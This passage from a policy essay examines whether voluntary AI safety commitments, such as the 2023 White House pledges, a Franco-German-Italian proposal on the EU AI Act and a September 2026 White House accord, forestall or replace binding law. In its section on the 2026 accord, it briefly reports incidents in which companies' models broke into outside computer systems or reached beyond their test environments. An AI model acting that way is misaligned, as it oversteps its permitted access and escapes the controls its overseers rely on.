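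The closest evidence on AI comes from a survey experiment in Lundgren and Tallberg's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In December 2025, they asked 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States to choose between pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI. The proposals differed in whether governments or technology firms would develop the rules, whether the rules aimed for safety or innovation, and whether they were national or international.

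People preferred rules developed by governments to rules developed by firms, but only by about 3 percentage points, compared with 12 for safety over innovation. People in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States preferred governments, Brazilians leaned slightly towards firms, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. People favoured governments when the proposals were about policing and warfare, but had no clear preference when they were about AI in the workplace, which would include hiring software.

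So people want AI regulated, but many don't feel strongly about who writes the rules. That might leave room for an industry to argue that its own rules are enough. Lundgren and Tallberg didn't test whether hearing about a pledge made people want a law less, so their results can't show that this argument would work. They did find that people who trusted technology firms supported AI regulation about as much as people who didn't. This is slight evidence that a better reputation wouldn't protect the firms from regulation.

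### When forestalling is harmful

Even if a pledge makes a law less likely, the public may not be worse off. In *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, Egorov and Harstad (2017) mathematically modeled how firms, activists and regulators respond to each other over time. In the model, the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs, since nobody has to draft or enforce a law if the firm changes its conduct without one. It also causes delay, presumably because a party can benefit from waiting to see whether another will act first.

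In Egorov and Harstad's model, who benefits from activism and self-regulation depends on whether a regulator is active. Without an active regulator, firms restrain themselves to avoid or end a boycott, and activists gain while firms lose. When a regulator is active, firms restrain themselves to forestall public regulation. Firms then gain and activists lose, since a pledge the activists win may take the place of a stricter law. The model's predictions are consistent with the greater use of self-regulation in the United States and of public regulation in Europe, but other explanations could also fit that difference.

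A pledge that makes a law less likely to pass can raise or lower the expected level of restraint. Suppose, for illustration, that a proposed law has a strength of 10, a pledge has a strength of 3, and the current rules have a strength of 0. Without the pledge, the law has a 50% chance of passing. With the pledge, it has a 30% chance, and if it passes it replaces the pledge.

- Without the pledge, the expected strength is 0.5 × 10 = 5.
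- If companies keep the pledge fully, it is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 3 = 5.1.
- If they keep half of it, it is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 1.5 = 4.05.

Forestalling a law is therefore not always harmful. The fully kept pledge makes the law much less likely but still leaves the public very slightly better protected on average. If companies keep less than about 95% of the pledge, however, the public is worse protected than it would be with no pledge. That standard is demanding, given that *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) found that companies differed widely in how well they kept their 2023 promises.

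The answer depends heavily on how much the pledge changes the law's chance of passing, which the experiments leave most uncertain. If the pledge reduced that chance only to 40%, companies would need to keep only about 56% of the pledge. If it made the law more likely to pass, as Dana and Nadler's results suggest is possible, even a badly kept pledge would be an improvement.

Averages can also mislead. If a harm stops only when protection reaches a strength of 10, a pledge of strength 3 only lowers the chance of reaching 10 from 50% to 30%. If the worst outcome is having no protection at all, a reliable pledge is more attractive than its average suggests.

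The same reasoning applies to delay, and it bears on the objection that ethics lobbying is a poor strategy because legislation catches up in the long run. Suppose instead that the law is certain to pass and would take effect in two years, while the pledge would start today. Over ten years, the law alone provides 8 × 10 = 80 units of protection. If the pledge delays the law by two more years and companies keep it fully, the total is 4 × 3 + 6 × 10 = 72. If the delay is only six months, the total is 82.5, so the public gains. The public breaks even if the delay is a little over ten months.

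## Voluntary commitments and AI legislation in the United States and Europe

Three cases from 2023 to 2026 test whether anyone has used voluntary AI ethics against a real law. In two, companies made promises to the White House. In the third, three European governments wanted codes of conduct to replace legal duties. The four questions from the first section apply to each case: whether a law was in prospect, whether anyone offered voluntary ethics as a reason against it, whether the law was good and necessary, and whether the offer changed the outcome.

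### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, and report publicly on what the models could and couldn't do. They also promised to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals them can run the model. The companies said they intended to keep these promises until regulations covering the same issues came into force.

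The July version covered only models more powerful overall than GPT-4 or any other model already released, so a company well behind the leaders might never have built a model it covered. In September the White House changed the wording to cover any model more powerful than the company's own best.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and colleagues broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and checked whether each of the 16 companies had met them, using only evidence the companies had made public by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had the six highest scores. Companies did worst on securing model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

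A zero means that the researchers found too little public evidence, which doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. A company with excellent security might reasonably say little about how it guards against theft by its own staff. Some of the companies that promised to protect model weights mostly don't develop models, and Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The scores could also be too high, since a company might describe a practice well but carry it out badly.

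The 53% is therefore not the share of promises that companies kept, which nobody can calculate from public information. Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments, because nobody set up a way to monitor them. They recommend what seems a sensible minimum, that companies publish a report, for example six months after signing, on what they did about each commitment and whether they would have done it anyway.

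The companies expected some form of regulation, since they tied their promises to its arrival, but the commitments weren't a response to a particular bill. The second question remains open, although the commitments were worded as a stopgap, which is slight evidence against ethics lobbying. At least one signatory was also asking for a strict law. In a 2023 policy paper, Microsoft proposed a new regulator that would license both advanced models and the data centres used to train them, according to *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026).

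The third question is hard to answer without a particular law to judge. On the fourth, President Biden issued an executive order with some mandatory requirements in October 2023, so the commitments didn't stop the government from acting. President Trump later rescinded the order but left the commitments in place, which is a modest point in favour of voluntary promises because it shows they can survive a change of government. Congress still hadn't passed a comprehensive law on advanced AI three years later. The commitments may have contributed to that, but Congress often fails to pass laws even when there are no voluntary commitments.

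### The three-country proposal for the EU AI Act

In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to put legal duties on developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other companies build products. France, Germany and Italy objected that November. In a joint paper that Reuters described in *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation* (2023), they proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead. Developers would have to publish "model cards" describing their models' capabilities and limits. The EU would impose no sanctions at first but could introduce them later if companies broke the code.

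The three governments' proposal comes closer to ethics lobbying than the 2023 White House commitments do, because the governments explicitly offered codes in place of duties already in a draft law. But they were governments, and they argued that the law should regulate the uses of AI instead of the technology itself, which is a view people can hold sincerely.

The French company Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha, which both build foundation models, lobbied against strict rules for these models. Mistral's advisers included Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs. The two companies mainly argued in public that such rules would put European firms at a disadvantage to American ones. That is ordinary lobbying, but it would become ethics lobbying if they also told ministers that a code of conduct would make the legal duties unnecessary. The published arguments don't show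 whether they did, or how much the companies influenced the joint paper.

The attempt to replace the duties mostly failed. Under the final Act, which negotiators agreed in December 2023, developers of general-purpose models must document them, give information to companies that build on them, have a policy on copyright and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Developers can still show compliance by following a code of practice, but the European Commission can fine a company for breaking the rules, up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

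The three governments may still have obtained a weaker law. The heaviest duties apply only to the most powerful models, a narrower scope than Parliament had voted for. But negotiators were already discussing separate tiers of duties before the joint paper, so it's unclear how much difference the paper made.

The duties on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them followed a year later. The EU has since postponed parts of the Act through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, which Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes as final. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems, which include hiring software, because it said the technical standards companies needed weren't ready. It proposed leaving the main duties on general-purpose models in place.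 Since the Commission's stated reason was late standards rather than a voluntary ethical commitment, the delay is evidence of ethics lobbying only if someone also used a voluntary code to argue for it.

### The September 2026 accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's term for AI. Some reports call it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It followed a series of incidents in which the companies' models had broken into outside computer systems or reached beyond their test environments. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of control that each company should set up:

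1. Controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether someone fixes the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

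The accord leaves open the possibility of turning these steps into law "over time". Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it. When a reporter asked why the public should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, Trump replied, "Because they're outstanding people." In December the White House added deadlines. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the six companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for the internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

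*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) points out that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had already promised to. But the accord addresses the main weakness of the 2023 commitments by having outsiders check each company. These auditors report to the company's own board, so the public may not learn what they find.

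In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Juan Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but thought it left other questions about governing advanced AI unanswered. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the accord was meant to balance regulation with room to innovate, and that innovation includes better ways to make models safe. This is a reasonable defence of voluntary rules, because a detailed AI statute could soon be out of date.

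Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US communications regulator, objects that the accord lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026) continues an argument from *The empty national AI policy framework*, his article on an earlier Trump policy, in which he wrote that "Power does not regulate itself." He asks whether the people who hold that power or democratic institutions that answer to the public will write the rules. Google and Meta, which signed the accord, donate to Brookings, the think tank that published both articles, so his criticism at least does not favor its funders.

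Wheeler's objection to the accord is strong. If a company designs its own controls, an auditor can confirm that they work as designed even when they require too little of the company. The minimum standards due in January could partly address this, depending on who writes them and how demanding they are.

### The bill that failed on the same day

Earlier on the day the companies signed, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a bill creating an AI Safety Board inside the Commerce Department, with power to set enforceable standards. Developers of the most advanced models would have to give the board access to a new model at least 45 days before release and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security. Warner asked for unanimous consent, which any senator can refuse, and Ted Cruz, a Republican, refused it.

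Cruz said the bill gave too much authority to the board and the department, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). He also wanted federal standards to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws, and said he was working with senators from both parties on a different bill about catastrophic risks. These are objections to a particular bill, and none of them depends on the accord.

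House Speaker Mike Johnson came closer to using the accord as a reason against legislation. After meeting the executives, he pushed back on calls for regulation and didn't commit to writing any law. He praised the industry's "statement of principles" and its layers of internal and external review instead of describing what a law should contain. This is the clearest example in the three cases of a legislator pointing to a voluntary commitment when discussing legislation. But Johnson is not a company, and he had other reasons for inaction. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that he called consensus "elusive" and said technology had overtaken the House's earlier proposals.

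Roll Call doesn't report any signatory's opinion of Warner's bill, so it's impossible to say whether the companies offered the accord as an alternative to it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told reporters that the accord was "a start" and not the only thing the companies would ever do. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports a similar remark by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility", which Basu took to mean that Sacks thought the job was done.

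The signatories also want quite different things from the law. Pielemeier and colleagues compared the policy statements of four of them, leaving out Nvidia and xAI:

| Company | Government power over new models | Outside audits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A new agency that could test models and block a dangerous release | Independent assessors, possibly assigned at random |
| OpenAI | A stronger federal testing centre, with no stated position on whether it could stop a release | Every state law should require them |
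| Google | Companies certify their own models to a body that industry funds and government supervises | Annual audits, at first of whether a company followed its own process |
| Meta | No review before release, but government access to partly trained models | Not mentioned |

Anthropic's position differs from the accord more than Warner's bill does, because Anthropic's position would allow the government to block a release. Meta argued that delaying a release "even by a month" could make the United States lose its lead, so it would probably oppose a rule that made it hand over a finished model 45 days early. If Meta's lobbyists tell senators that the accord makes such a rule unnecessary, that would be good evidence on the second question, but their dislike of the rule alone is not.

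It is up to supporters of Warner's bill to argue that it was good and necessary. They have a decent case that some law is needed, because the incidents happened while companies were largely policing themselves. Brian Schatz, who co-sponsored the bill, added that companies preparing for enormous stock market listings have a strong reason to put shareholders first. But Cruz could accept all of this and still think the board had too much power.

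The accord probably didn't decide the bill's fate that day. Trump had promised that morning never to "stifle" AI, and Cruz had his own objections. A later effect is more plausible because six of the largest companies acted together, and in the environmental experiments, industry-wide pledges reduced support for strict laws the most, including among officials. Congress could also eventually turn the accord's four layers into law but leave out early government access to models. The accord would then have helped revise legislation, in Floridi's sense, although someone would still have to show that the stricter version was necessary.

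### State laws and companies that ask for regulation

Several states have passed binding laws despite the voluntary commitments. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), the law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, gives them 72 hours to report critical incidents, and carries a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois went further in July 2026, becoming the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

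These laws are strong evidence that pledges do not reliably prevent legislation. But a federal law could override them, as Cruz and the Trump administration have wanted. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), written about a federal proposal from Senator Maria Cantwell, argues that a federal law must do this because a patchwork of state rules is costly and confusing. That argument does not depend on voluntary ethics. But if companies told Congress that the accord made it safe to override Illinois's audit requirement before anything equally strict replaced it, they would be using a pledge in a new way, to remove an existing law rather than prevent a new one.

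Some companies have asked for binding federal rules. TechTarget's *The AI safety crunch and how enterprises should deal with it* (2026) reports that OpenAI called for mandatory national legislation in September 2026. In the same month, *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reported that OpenAI was the strongest supporter of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee. Its competitor Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups were sceptical because they thought the talks might let the industry police itself. So a company can support legislation and still be suspected of wanting self-regulation.

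Two months after he signed the accord, Amodei proposed much stricter legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Developers of the most advanced models would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside their companies. The government could block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture".

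Companies are therefore accused of self-interest whether they avoid law or seek it. Both accusations can be true of the same company, which might use a pledge to stop a strict law and then lobby for a mild one that burdens its competitors. Ochigame made a similar point about large companies that prefer moderate regulation to none. But if signing a pledge and asking for a law both count as proof of bad faith, nothing a company does could count in its favour. A law that serves a company's interests may also still be a good one.

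Different evidence would support each charge. A record of a company citing its pledge to argue against a law would support the charge of ethics lobbying. It would also be revealing if a company publicly asked for regulation in general while its lobbyists opposed every serious bill.

Whether a company's support for regulation looks like an attempt at capture depends on who bears the cost of the rules it wants. If a law required audits that cost $10 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on them, while a start-up with $20 million would spend half. A large company that fought to include the start-up without a good safety reason would seem to be trying to get rid of a competitor. A threshold like New York's removes most of this advantage, because the audits would cost even the smallest company covered no more than 2% of its revenue.

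Amodei's waiting period would apply first to the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic, which counts somewhat against Sacks's charge. Anthropic might still gain if the government blocked a competitor's training, or if the required tests closely matched Anthropic's existing practices. One could judge whether Anthropic wants the public protection or the commercial advantage by how it responds when legislators keep the restrictions that bind it but remove the terms that favour it.
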